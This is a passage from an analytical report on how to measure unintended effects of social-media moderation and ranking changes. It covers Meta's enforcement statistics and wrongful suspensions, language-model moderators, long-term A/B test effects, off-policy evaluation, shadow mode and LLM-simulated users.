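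Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff estimate precision by re-examining samples of removed content. Precision does not account for violations that the company never removed. The very high threshold in the table above also achieves 91% precision but misses half the violations. Interpreting precision therefore also requires prevalence, which Meta estimates from samples of what people view.

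For most kinds of violation, Meta reports little change in prevalence. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content; fewer mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
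| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months. Some of the increase is real, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much. For the second quarter of 2025, before the labelling changed, Meta attributed a rise directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the damage. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the figures alone, because Meta was admitting a downside of its own policy.

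Outside critics describe a much larger deterioration. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* summarises a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, on abuse aimed at American elected officials. The report compares two periods, and political hostility may have grown between them for other reasons. Its findings don't contradict Meta's figures, because threats against politicians make up so little of what people view that they could quadruple without visibly changing prevalence across the platform.

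### Disputed suspensions

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post, but Meta's precision figures don't establish how often users lose accounts by mistake, because the company defines precision in terms of pieces of content.

*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and allowed no other. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts that the New York Times raised with it, which may be true but does not show that the bans were correct.

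Sources also disagree about who decides appeals. Constantin describes an automated system rejecting Hanson's appeal, but Meta wrote that same month that people make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that by June the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had "due process concerns" about the bans.

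In some cases the system may have judged the content correctly but punished the wrong person. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so a more accurate content classifier would not have helped her.

Others involve no judgment about content. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of protest in the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the organisers, the No Kings coalition, for about 90 minutes. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then changed its explanation overnight, saying its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Meta apologised (Business Standard, *Claude AI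 tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026). Both explanations attribute the suspension to a burst of activity. Large protests naturally produce such bursts, so a rule that works well on ordinary days may fail when an account matters most.

Suspending accounts and restricting posts can lead critics to suspect political motives. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that unexplained suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. In Brazil's presidential election that October, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors, but Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined this explanation.

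That inference is too quick, because classifiers often make different mistakes about different groups without anyone intending it, as the dialect example shows, and Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. But losing reach before a vote would harm a candidate even if nobody intended it. In the German and American cases, lists of wrongly suspended accounts can't establish a political pattern either, since nobody outside Meta knows how often it wrongly suspends other accounts. Meta could settle much of this by publishing error rates for suspensions by type of account.

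### Language models as moderators

Meta has been replacing reviewers with large language models. In early 2025, it said it had begun testing models trained on its written rules and was using them to take posts out of review queues when the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule. The Financial Times, as cited by Wallace, reported that by June 2026 the models handled about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

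Meta says that, on average, the AI models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It also says that in an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

Meta employees, however, told the Guardian that the company's moderation models handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that cuts had halved the staff of some teams, making it harder to get mistakes fixed.

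Both accounts could be right. Suppose human reviewers misjudge 10% of posts in every language, and a model misjudges 8% of English posts and 15% of posts in other languages. If nine posts in ten are in English, the model's average error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate, even though users who write in other languages are worse off. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but this doesn't show how accurate the newer systems are in each language. Error rates for each language would resolve the disagreement, but Meta's averages don't provide them.

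Automation can also cause many mistakes at once, because a single model or rule tends to misjudge every post of the same kind, whereas human reviewers misjudge different posts at different times. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta did not say whether a language model was involved, but the bug shows how abruptly one fault can affect a centralised system.

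The best evidence of a benefit from live use is that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but it had also said it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence in the reports covering this period. If the models that measure nudity miss the same images as the models that remove it, those images would disappear from the statistics while staying on the platform. The improvement is probably real, since Meta had found gaps and deployed a tool to close them, but a human-labelled sample would be stronger evidence.

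### Evasion, self-censorship and departure

People who want to break a rule adapt to its enforcement. A drug seller, for instance, can replace the name of a drug with an emoji. If half the violators in the earlier example adopt a code that the classifier recognises only 20% of the time, the share of violations it catches falls from 95% to 57.5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Removals fall too, which a team might mistake for better behaviour. Retraining the classifier on the new code then risks removing innocent posts that use the same emoji. Meta says its newer models are better at following code words and fast-changing slang, which should shorten the time it takes to recognise a new code, but violators will keep adapting.

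Users who follow the rules may adapt by also avoiding subjects that the rules allow. This is most likely when they don't know what the rules prohibit, which is true of many users. In a Meta programme that let people clear a first minor violation by taking a short course, nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule.

Hidden penalties can make creators more cautious than the rules require. Instagram's Account Status tools, updated in 2023, are supposed to tell creators whether it has restricted them, but LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory* (2026) describes research in which creators called the tools "performative transparency". Creators who lose reach without explanation have to guess whether the cause was a penalty or a dull post, and some may drop a permitted topic to be safe. The size of this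 effect is very hard to estimate because moderation logs don't record posts that people decided not to write.

Some people respond to moderation changes by leaving for other services. The platform can see that an account has gone quiet but usually can't tell where its owner went. When rule-breakers leave, the prevalence of violating material on the platform falls whether or not they post the same material elsewhere. A fall in violations after a crackdown is therefore weak evidence that less of the material is circulating across the internet.

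## When do unintended effects appear?

Unintended effects can appear within minutes of a release or take years, depending mainly on what has to change first. A coding fault affects requests as soon as the new version handles them. The novelty of a change takes days to wear off, and users take weeks or months to form new habits or decide to leave. A feedback loop can't start until the model has retrained on the new behaviour. Since most tests last two weeks or less, they catch coding faults far more reliably than changes in users' habits.

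### From minutes to days

Faults are usually quick to find because they have large effects and the data on them accumulate fast. Suppose a fault raises the share of feed requests that fail from 0.1% to 1%. If 100,000 users have the new version and each makes ten requests a day, the platform handles 10,000 of their requests in about 15 minutes. Around 100 would fail instead of the usual 10, and chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

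A change that works correctly can also have an instant effect. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos partly by how long people watched them, instead of relying on clicks, and views immediately fell by 20%. Views fall at once when a system stops promoting videos that people open and abandon, whether or not viewers prefer the result. The company kept the change, but an automatic rule against any large fall in views would have stopped it.

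Novelty effects occur in the first days, when people try something because it is new. The reverse also happens when regular users resist a change until they get used to it. When Pinterest tested badges, small markers that signal something new, the number of daily users soon rose by 7%, but the long-run gain was 2.5%. Launching the badges was still the right decision for usage, but a forecast based on the early figure would have been nearly three times the long-run gain.

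The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that novelty effects are common, but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data from its tests. This removes some of the effect of users' early curiosity from the results, but it can't reveal an effect that has not yet begun.

### Habits that take months to change

Effects on whether people keep coming back are especially slow. On social media, according to the workshop's participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along an exponential curve, then

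effect after t days = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

In a test, the effect would reach 15% of its final size after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A change that will eventually reduce the platform's daily users by 1% would have reduced them by only 0.28% after two weeks. Detecting the smaller loss with the same confidence takes about 13 times as many users. These figures assume that the effect approaches its final size exponentially. Google found that a similar curve fitted its tests of how many advertisements to show.

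*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order. After ten days, those users were spending 3% less time on the platform, and their time spent was still falling when the test ended. In a separate experiment in 2020, a similar feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the longer duration may explain only part of the difference in results.

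Welcome effects can grow slowly too. When YouTube diversified its home page recommendations, more people watched at least one video a day, and the gain increased during a test of more than four months. At Pandora, a music streaming service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Part of the delay comes from billing cycles. A subscriber who dislikes a change may not cancel until the next monthly renewal, which a two-week test may miss. Habits also delay the response, because people need several disappointing visits before they conclude that a service has got worse.

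### When the early result points the wrong way

A team can tolerate an effect that shrinks or grows, as long as its direction stays the same. Most of the workshop's participants, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, thought reversals were rare and that published research exaggerates them because they make interesting reading. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

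The participants said reversals are more common when a platform changes how it judges the quality or relevance of content, when a game pushes players hard to spend money, and in some price tests. Most of the best-known cases involve quality or relevance.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
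| Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Post views about 0.4% higher after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

In each case, something that produced activity in the short term made people less willing to return later. For example, a misleading headline gets clicks, but readers who feel cheated often enough open the app less. Facebook called its experiment the "minimal integrity holdout". The quality terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content (pages that exist mainly to show advertisements).

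The evidence for these cases is weaker than it appears in the table. The first-month figure for the Facebook holdout comes from an internal document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Both accounts of YouTube's test come from Cristos Goodrow, who helped build its recommender system. In his 2021 post for YouTube, he reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months but leaves out the initial fall. Still, the four cases come from three companies and share a plausible mechanism, which is enough reason to distrust a short test of a quality term.

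Meta still withholds some enforcement to measure its effects, but it now describes a different design. Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, describes exempting a small subset of violating content from immediate action so that the company can compare posts it acted on with posts it left alone. This design could not reproduce the two-year result, which depended on keeping the same users in the same group.

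The Netflix figure is only partly reassuring. A 5% disagreement rate means that ten of the 200 decisions would have changed. On a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year, the same rate would change 500 decisions, though nobody knows whether it applies elsewhere. Two months is also short for a subscription service, and Facebook's reversal came sometime between one month and two years.

The longest tests are not typical either, because teams stop a test early if the effect is very large, particularly if it is bad, and reserve the longest holdouts for their most important changes. Companies therefore know less about how harmful effects develop than about how beneficial ones do. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on reversals. For a routine change, it is sensible to assume by default that the direction of a two-week result will last, but the result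 is weak evidence of the long-term direction for a change to quality terms or notifications.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns usage and revenue, and harm can develop differently over time. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) lists compulsive use and lost sleep among the harms a product can cause even if no single post is objectionable. In a usage test, someone who stays up until three every night watching videos counts as a success. If the person is still doing so two years later, the effect on usage has the same direction, but the harm has probably grown.

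Platforms can survey people about such harms, but ordinary tests often lack the precision to detect a difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how many users say they have experienced harassment, for example, but seldom change satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure. Few reversals in well-being are known, but this is therefore poor evidence that they don't happen.

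### Predicting the long term from a short test

Companies can't wait two years for every decision, so they use surrogates, short-term measures that predict long-term effects. The simplest surrogate for a long-term outcome is the same outcome measured early, such as daily users in the second week as a guide to daily users in six months. More elaborate versions combine several measures:

predicted long-term effect = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ

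Each d is the change's short-term effect on one measure, such as clicks, and each b is the estimated long-term value of one unit of that measure.

Estimating b is difficult. Suppose that, in a platform's logs, people who open one more post a day are two percentage points more likely to be active six months later. A new ranking that favours clickbait leads people to open 0.1 more posts a day, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.2 points. But the people in the logs may have opened more posts because they had more free time or liked the platform better. Clickbait increases neither, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

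Researchers checked methods of this kind against a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora. Estimates from observational data were often biased, even with elaborate statistical corrections, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their margins of error can also be too narrow, because they account for chance but not for mistakes in the formula's assumptions.

Learning b from past experiments avoids the free-time problem, because random assignment balances free time between the groups. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the formula, and many companies have too few. Chance differences between the groups also cause error. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will be more active both in the first week and six months later, so the early measure will seem to have predicted the later one.

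Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to expose this error. Analysts reshuffle the users into fake treatment and control groups, so there is no real effect to find, but strong relationships between short-term and long-term measures still appear. One remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves and measure the short-term effect in one and the long-term effect in the other. This works because chance variation in one half is unrelated to chance variation in the other.

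Even a sound surrogate can fail when a team applies it to a new kind of change. Suppose activity on day 7 has reliably predicted activity on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seventh day, which would raise day-7 activity without making anyone more likely to stay. Permanent changes are also a problem. Many surrogate methods assume that the whole long-term effect passes through the early measures, but a new ranking keeps affecting people after the test ends.

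Surrogates can still be useful despite these problems, because a launch decision often needs only the direction of the effect. Participants from two organisations said that surrogates built from their logs usually led to the same decisions as the long-term results. Workshop participants broadly agreed that simply measuring the outcome itself early was often hard to improve on. This works poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, for radical changes, and for outcomes with no obvious short-term version, such as monthly users in a two-week test. It also fails when the effect reverses over time. Early time spent would have counted against Facebook's notification change, and early watch time against YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos.

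### When the wrong people leave

A harmful change can improve a platform's averages by driving people away. Suppose a group has 1,000 users, half of whom watch 10 minutes a day and half 60, for an average of 35. If a change makes 100 of the light users leave and affects nobody else, the average among those who remain rises to 37.8 minutes, although total viewing has fallen. A team can avoid this error by counting everyone originally assigned to the group, including those who left, which gives an average of 34 minutes.

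Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, describes a problem that this correction doesn't solve. In Ma's model, new users arrive in every period and each existing user may leave for good at the end of it:

chance of leaving = (1 − q)(1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the person's recommendations, and e is everything else that makes the person likely to stay, such as personality or free time. The platform can't observe e. The number of users stays constant when as many people join as leave.

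In Ma's example, the old version serves one segment of users well (q = 0.75) and another badly (q = 0.25). The segments attract equal numbers of new users, and in each segment half the new users have e = 0.75 and half have e = 0.25. Because well-served people stay longer, they make up three-quarters of the users at any time. The new version raises quality to about 0.44 for the badly served segment and lowers it to about 0.70 for the well-served one. If a million people arrive in each period, Ma's formulas give the following results.

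| | Old version | New version, first period | New version, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of recommendations | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Users at the end of the period | 7.11 million | 7.14 million | 6.86 million |

A one-period A/B test would show better recommendations and fewer departures. In that period, the new version keeps about 125,000 users who would have left and loses 94,000 who would have stayed. But many of the users it loses would have stayed for a long time, while many of those it keeps will leave soon anyway. The total number of users remains above its old level until the seventh period, then settles about 3.5% below it.

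The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. It happens only when the badly served users gain a lot and the others lose a little. In every case where both test measures mislead, the proportional gain is more than nine times the loss. Many platforms also change their systems so often that they may never settle into a steady state. Ma suggests looking for real examples at companies where layoffs or a reorganisation left a recommender system running with little further development.

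Short tests have a related bias towards frequent users. Someone who opens an app on one random day a month has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a one-week test, while a daily user is certain to appear. If occasional users respond differently, the test will give a wrong estimate of the effect on the whole population, however many people it includes.

### After retraining: the sleep-reminder experiment

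The campaign that encouraged people to go to sleep but instead kept them watching is an unusually well-documented case of an effect that continued after the campaign ended. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran it from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminder clips, which were generally under 30 seconds long. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and, when they were on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., added a constant to the ranking score of every reminder clip.

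The boost stopped once one clip had appeared in a person's feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives each day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still receive the clips through the ordinary ranking.

The 14.75% rise in late-night use is an average over the whole treatment group, including the large majority who never received a reminder. If the campaign affected only people who received one, late-night use rose by about 93% among those who received a reminder because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large response to one short video, but two checks support the basic result. The groups did not differ significantly among users who never opened the app at night during the campaign, or in their viewing of live streams,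 which the boost did not affect.

A separate week-by-week analysis gives a slightly lower figure for the campaign week and shows how the effect faded.

| Period | Rise in late-night use | Rise in total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week after | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks after | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | 3.6% | Not statistically significant |

The rise in late-night use remained clear through the eighth week. The estimated rise in total use was only borderline statistically significant after the campaign, and by the seventh week it was indistinguishable from zero.

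Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to retraining. A system that rarely shows someone celebrities collects little evidence that the person wants more of them. In the researchers' model, the platform changes its recommendations only if

w × |true taste − estimated taste| > threshold

where w is the weight that new data receive. Suppose a person's true taste for celebrity content is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. If routine viewing has a weight of 0.1, the left side is 0.04 and nothing changes. If the campaign provides more informative data, with a weight of 0.5, the left side is 0.2 and the estimate rises to 0.4. It stays there after the boost ends.

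A rival explanation is that the clips worked as advertisements. Seeing a favourite actor may have given people an appetite for entertainment that lasted for weeks, whatever the system learned. To compare the two explanations, the researchers separated what the platform recommended from what people chose to watch:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

Across 38 video categories, recommendations shifted towards those, such as games and anime, that the platform had tended to show to fans of celebrity content. People also played a larger share of their recommendations in almost every category, and the increase had no significant link to celebrity content. If the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been larger in the categories linked to celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the system had also become better at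 choosing videos within each category. They accept that the clips might have made people fonder of the platform overall, but the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

Retraining is the better-supported explanation, but the evidence for it has gaps. The share of celebrity videos in people's recommendations rose only from 2.03% to about 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign, so most of the effect would have to come from better choices within categories, which the researchers infer but don't observe. The shift towards games and anime might also result from the extra viewing, if people watch more of both late at night. The model predicts the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates followed that pattern but were not statistically significant.

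The platform could settle the question by running a similar campaign and excluding the resulting data from training for a random half of the users who received it. If late-night viewing returned to normal sooner in that half than in the other, retraining on the campaign data would be responsible for the difference.

Retraining may also have affected the control group, because the platform trains its model on all users' behaviour. If the model learned from the treatment group and then changed the control group's feeds in the same direction, the measured difference would be smaller than the true effect. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the distortion to be limited, since only a tenth of users received the treatment and each person's feed depends mostly on their own history.

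The campaign may have worked for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before it began, late-night use was about 2.4% lower in the treatment group. This result is only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the reminders slightly discouraged late-night use among people who normally slept at that hour, while the people who most needed them stayed up longer.

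## What can be checked before any user is affected?

Before launch, engineers can see what a new system would decide, but they can only estimate how users would respond. Checks at this stage are therefore better at finding faults and wrong moderation decisions than at predicting changes in users' habits.

### Replaying old logs

Engineers replay a log by giving the new system past requests and comparing its choices with what users did at the time. Suppose the old system showed someone a football clip and she watched it. If the new system picks the same clip, that counts as a success. If it picks a cookery video she would have liked more, that counts as a failure, because she was never shown it and so could not have watched it. Simple replay therefore favours new systems that resemble the old one.

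*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to estimate a new recommender's click rate from past visits, tested on Yahoo's front page. The method needs a log of visits in which the site picked the article at random. Engineers keep only the visits in which the new system would have picked the article the visitor saw. The click rate among those visits is an unbiased estimate of the new system's click rate, and it agreed well with live tests. The method needs a large log, because with 20 candidate articles only about one visit in 20 is kept. Collecting the log also affects users, since the site has to show some visitors random articles.

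A platform can instead add a smaller element of chance to its choices and record how likely it was to show each item. The inverse-propensity estimate then corrects for the old system's preferences:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × r

Here n is the number of logged events and r is the outcome of each one, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The old system had probability p_old of showing the logged item to that event's user, and the new system would have probability p_new.

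Suppose the old system showed an item with probability 2% and the new one would show it with probability 10%. Each logged outcome for that item gets a weight of 5 (10% divided by 2%). Over 10,000 requests, the old system showed the item about 200 times. If 30 people clicked, the estimate for the new system is 150 clicks, which is what it would get by showing the item 1,000 times at the same click rate.

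Large weights make the estimate noisy. In this example, chance would typically move the figure by about 27 clicks, compared with 12 in a live test of the same size. If the old probability had been 0.01%, the weight would be 1,000, so a single click would count as 1,000. Engineers can cap the weights, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that in some cases a biased estimate of this kind has a smaller overall error than an unbiased one.

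Weighting cannot correct for an item that the old system never showed. The log contains no outcome to weight, so the formula in effect counts the outcome as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these gaps blind spots and proves that even unlimited data would not remove the error.

Counting zero for posts that the old system never showed makes the new system look worse than it is if the team measures clicks, but better than it is if the team measures complaints. Suppose 1% of views under the old system lead to a complaint, and the new system would give a fifth of its places to posts that the old one never showed. If 5% of views of those posts would lead to a complaint, the true rate under the new system is 1.8%, but the formula gives 0.8%. The team would expect complaints to fall, when in fact they would nearly double.

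The average weight can reveal this problem. It is about 1 if the old system had some chance of showing everything the new one would show. In this example it would be 0.8, because a fifth of the new system's choices are items the old system had no chance of showing. Sachdeva and colleagues found that considering only new systems that rarely choose such items works particularly well, but this also limits how different the new system can be.

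Logs often lack the data needed to evaluate a new system because many old systems always make the same choice in the same situation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) partly solves this by using nearly identical situations in which the old system made different choices. Whole feeds are harder to evaluate. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten posts from 100 candidates, so the old system has almost certainly never shown the exact feed that the new one would produce. Engineers have to simplify, for example by assuming that users' response to a post doesn't depend on the posts around it.

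### Do offline results predict live ones?

Offline results predict some live outcomes, but not reliably enough to replace a live test. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) quotes Netflix researchers who found offline experiments less predictive of A/B test results than they would have liked. An offline test of the recommendations alone would also miss clicks taken from other parts of the page. The review describes such a case at Google News, where a change brought the recommendations more clicks but did not increase total clicks.

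More recent evidence is also mixed. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a two-week live test at the online retailer OTTO, with about 26.5 million impressions split among five groups. One offline measure was recall, the share of the items a user later chose that were among the system's top 20 suggestions. Higher recall predicted more clicks but a lower rate of purchases, so a team that knew only the recall scores could have misjudged the purchase rate. Favouring recall over a second offline measure still sold more units overall.

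Bougie and Watanabe (2025) found in *SimUSER* that, on a food recommendation platform, settings chosen for offline accuracy performed about as well in live use as the existing system. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared offline and live results for 20 versions of a tool that suggests code. Some offline tests were associated with particular live outcomes, but the comparison did not produce an offline ranking reliable enough for engineers to pick the best version. This evidence comes from code suggestions rather than feeds, but few companies publish such comparisons for so many versions.

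### Shadow mode for moderation

Moderation systems are easier to check before launch than recommenders, because reviewers can judge the decisions a new system makes in shadow mode. The team concentrates on posts where the old and new systems disagree, since only those can show which system is better.

Suppose the systems disagree on 30,000 of 10 million posts, and reviewers label a random 500 of each kind of disagreement. Scaling up from those labels gives these estimates:

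| | Only the new system would remove | Only the old system removed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual violations | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Permitted posts (false positives) | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The new system would catch 9,000 more violations and make 1,000 more false positives. The margin of error on each figure is about 970 posts, so the gain is clear but the rise in false positives could be close to zero. The team should also label some posts where the two systems agree. Otherwise it won't find the mistakes they share, such as missing a new code word for a drug.

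Breaking the errors down by language takes more labels. If a tenth of the 20,000 posts are in a less common language, only about 50 of the 500 labels will cover it. If reviewers find that 40 of those 50 posts are permitted, the system is wrong on 80% of the posts in that language, compared with 36% of the others. The margin of error for the smaller group is about 11 percentage points, so the team would notice a gap this large but could miss a smaller one. Labelling a separate sample for each language solves this, provided the reviewers know the language and its dialects well. Breakdowns by race or religion are harder because platforms often lack the data, a problem that also weakened the test of Instagram's suspension rules.

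Shadow mode logs the new system's decisions without applying them, so it can't show how people would react. Users have no new removals to appeal, violators have no reason to invent new code words, and other users have no reason to avoid a topic. Shadow mode can also exaggerate how much the new system would remove. If the system would have suspended a spammer on Monday, the account is still active on Tuesday, and the log counts Tuesday's spam as additional removals, even though the suspension would have prevented it.

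### Comparing feeds and testing difficult cases

No fixed set of rules defines a good feed, but people can judge which of two feeds is better. Engineers take a past request, generate the old and new feeds for it, and show them side by side, unlabeled and in random order. A reviewer chooses the better one and notes any problems, such as five posts in a row from the same account. If reviewers prefer the new feed in 120 of 200 randomly chosen pairs, its win rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. To look for faults, the team can instead choose the requests where the two feeds differ most.

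Human review can expose clickbait that a model predicting clicks would score highly. However, reviewers who don't know a user can't tell whether that person wants a sixth video about fishing. Volunteers can judge their own feeds better, but carefully comparing feeds at a desk is unlike scrolling in bed at midnight, and it doesn't show whether they would still be using the app in six months.

Random samples contain few unusual cases, so a team also needs a set of difficult cases with agreed answers. For moderation, these might include news footage of a massacre, a slur quoted by the person it was aimed at, and a drug advert written in emoji. For ranking, they might include a user with no history and a post with an enormous score. A test with extreme scores could have revealed that Facebook's ranking scores had no upper limit. Replaying traffic from past protests could show whether a new security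 rule would suspend the organisers' accounts.

A system that correctly handles all 300 difficult cases in a test collection could still get about 1% of similar cases wrong. The collection also becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the system until it passes, so the team needs to add new cases regularly, including posts that staff write to try to evade the system.

### Simulated users

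Engineers can use simulation to try to predict users' reactions without involving real people. In recent versions, a large language model receives a description of a person and a feed, then chooses which posts to like, share or ignore. Engineers could test a change on thousands of these simulated users overnight.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for recommender systems. The researchers simulated 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform, using information from before each test to create one simulated user for each real one. Their predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated more closely with the real results than those of rival simulators. After the platform adopted settings chosen with the simulator, its average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.521 under the original system and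 0.535 with settings chosen for offline accuracy. These figures come from logs collected after deployment, so other differences may have contributed unless the platform assigned users at random. The tests also measured engagement, which can rise at first even when a change eventually drives people away.

Results for marketing tests are less encouraging. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past experiments at a large online retailer, using 1,000 simulated customers for each. The simulator's average error was several times larger than a typical real effect. It predicted the direction correctly in 70% of cases, but always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and the simulator tended to predict improvements. The real results were also noisy, so even a repeat experiment would have agreed with the original only 69% of the time.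 Hut and Masoero therefore don't treat the 70% as clear evidence that the simulator could predict direction. Correcting the simulator with data on customers' earlier behaviour made its estimates of effect size far more accurate in the 16 experiments where they tried this.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to predict which version did better in 40 marketing tests, having excluded tests without a clear outcome. The predictions were right in 75% of tests of clicks and 80% of tests of subscriptions. Accuracy fell to as little as 40% when the simulated customers judged each version separately instead of comparing the two. The researchers chose the best question format using the same 40 tests, so the higher figures may be optimistic. *SimGym* (2026) also reports reliable predictions for changes to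 online shop pages. Choosing between two adverts or shop pages is much simpler than responding to a social feed for weeks.

Social networks are harder to simulate because people influence each other. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreated a 2012 Facebook experiment that encouraged people to vote. As in the real experiment, messages naming friends who were voting worked better than a general appeal. But the simulated direct effect on turnout was 3.9 percentage points, ten times the real effect of 0.39. For every vote produced directly, the simulation produced about 0.4 extra votes through friends, compared with about 4.7 in the real experiment. The difference in size may be partly because simulated users saw messages for up to a month and real users saw them for a day.

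Even the correct direction is weak evidence in this case, because the language model may have read about the original experiment during training. Larooij and Törnberg warn in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) that models can reproduce known events this way. They reviewed 35 social simulations and found that many relied only on subjective judgments of whether the behaviour looked believable. A believable conversation doesn't show that the simulated people would respond correctly to a change. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) applied a stricter test by comparing a simulation with a real forum. The simulation matched the amount of activity and the topics better than it matched who interacted with whom or where toxic comments appeared, which are the patterns a moderation team would need it to reproduce.

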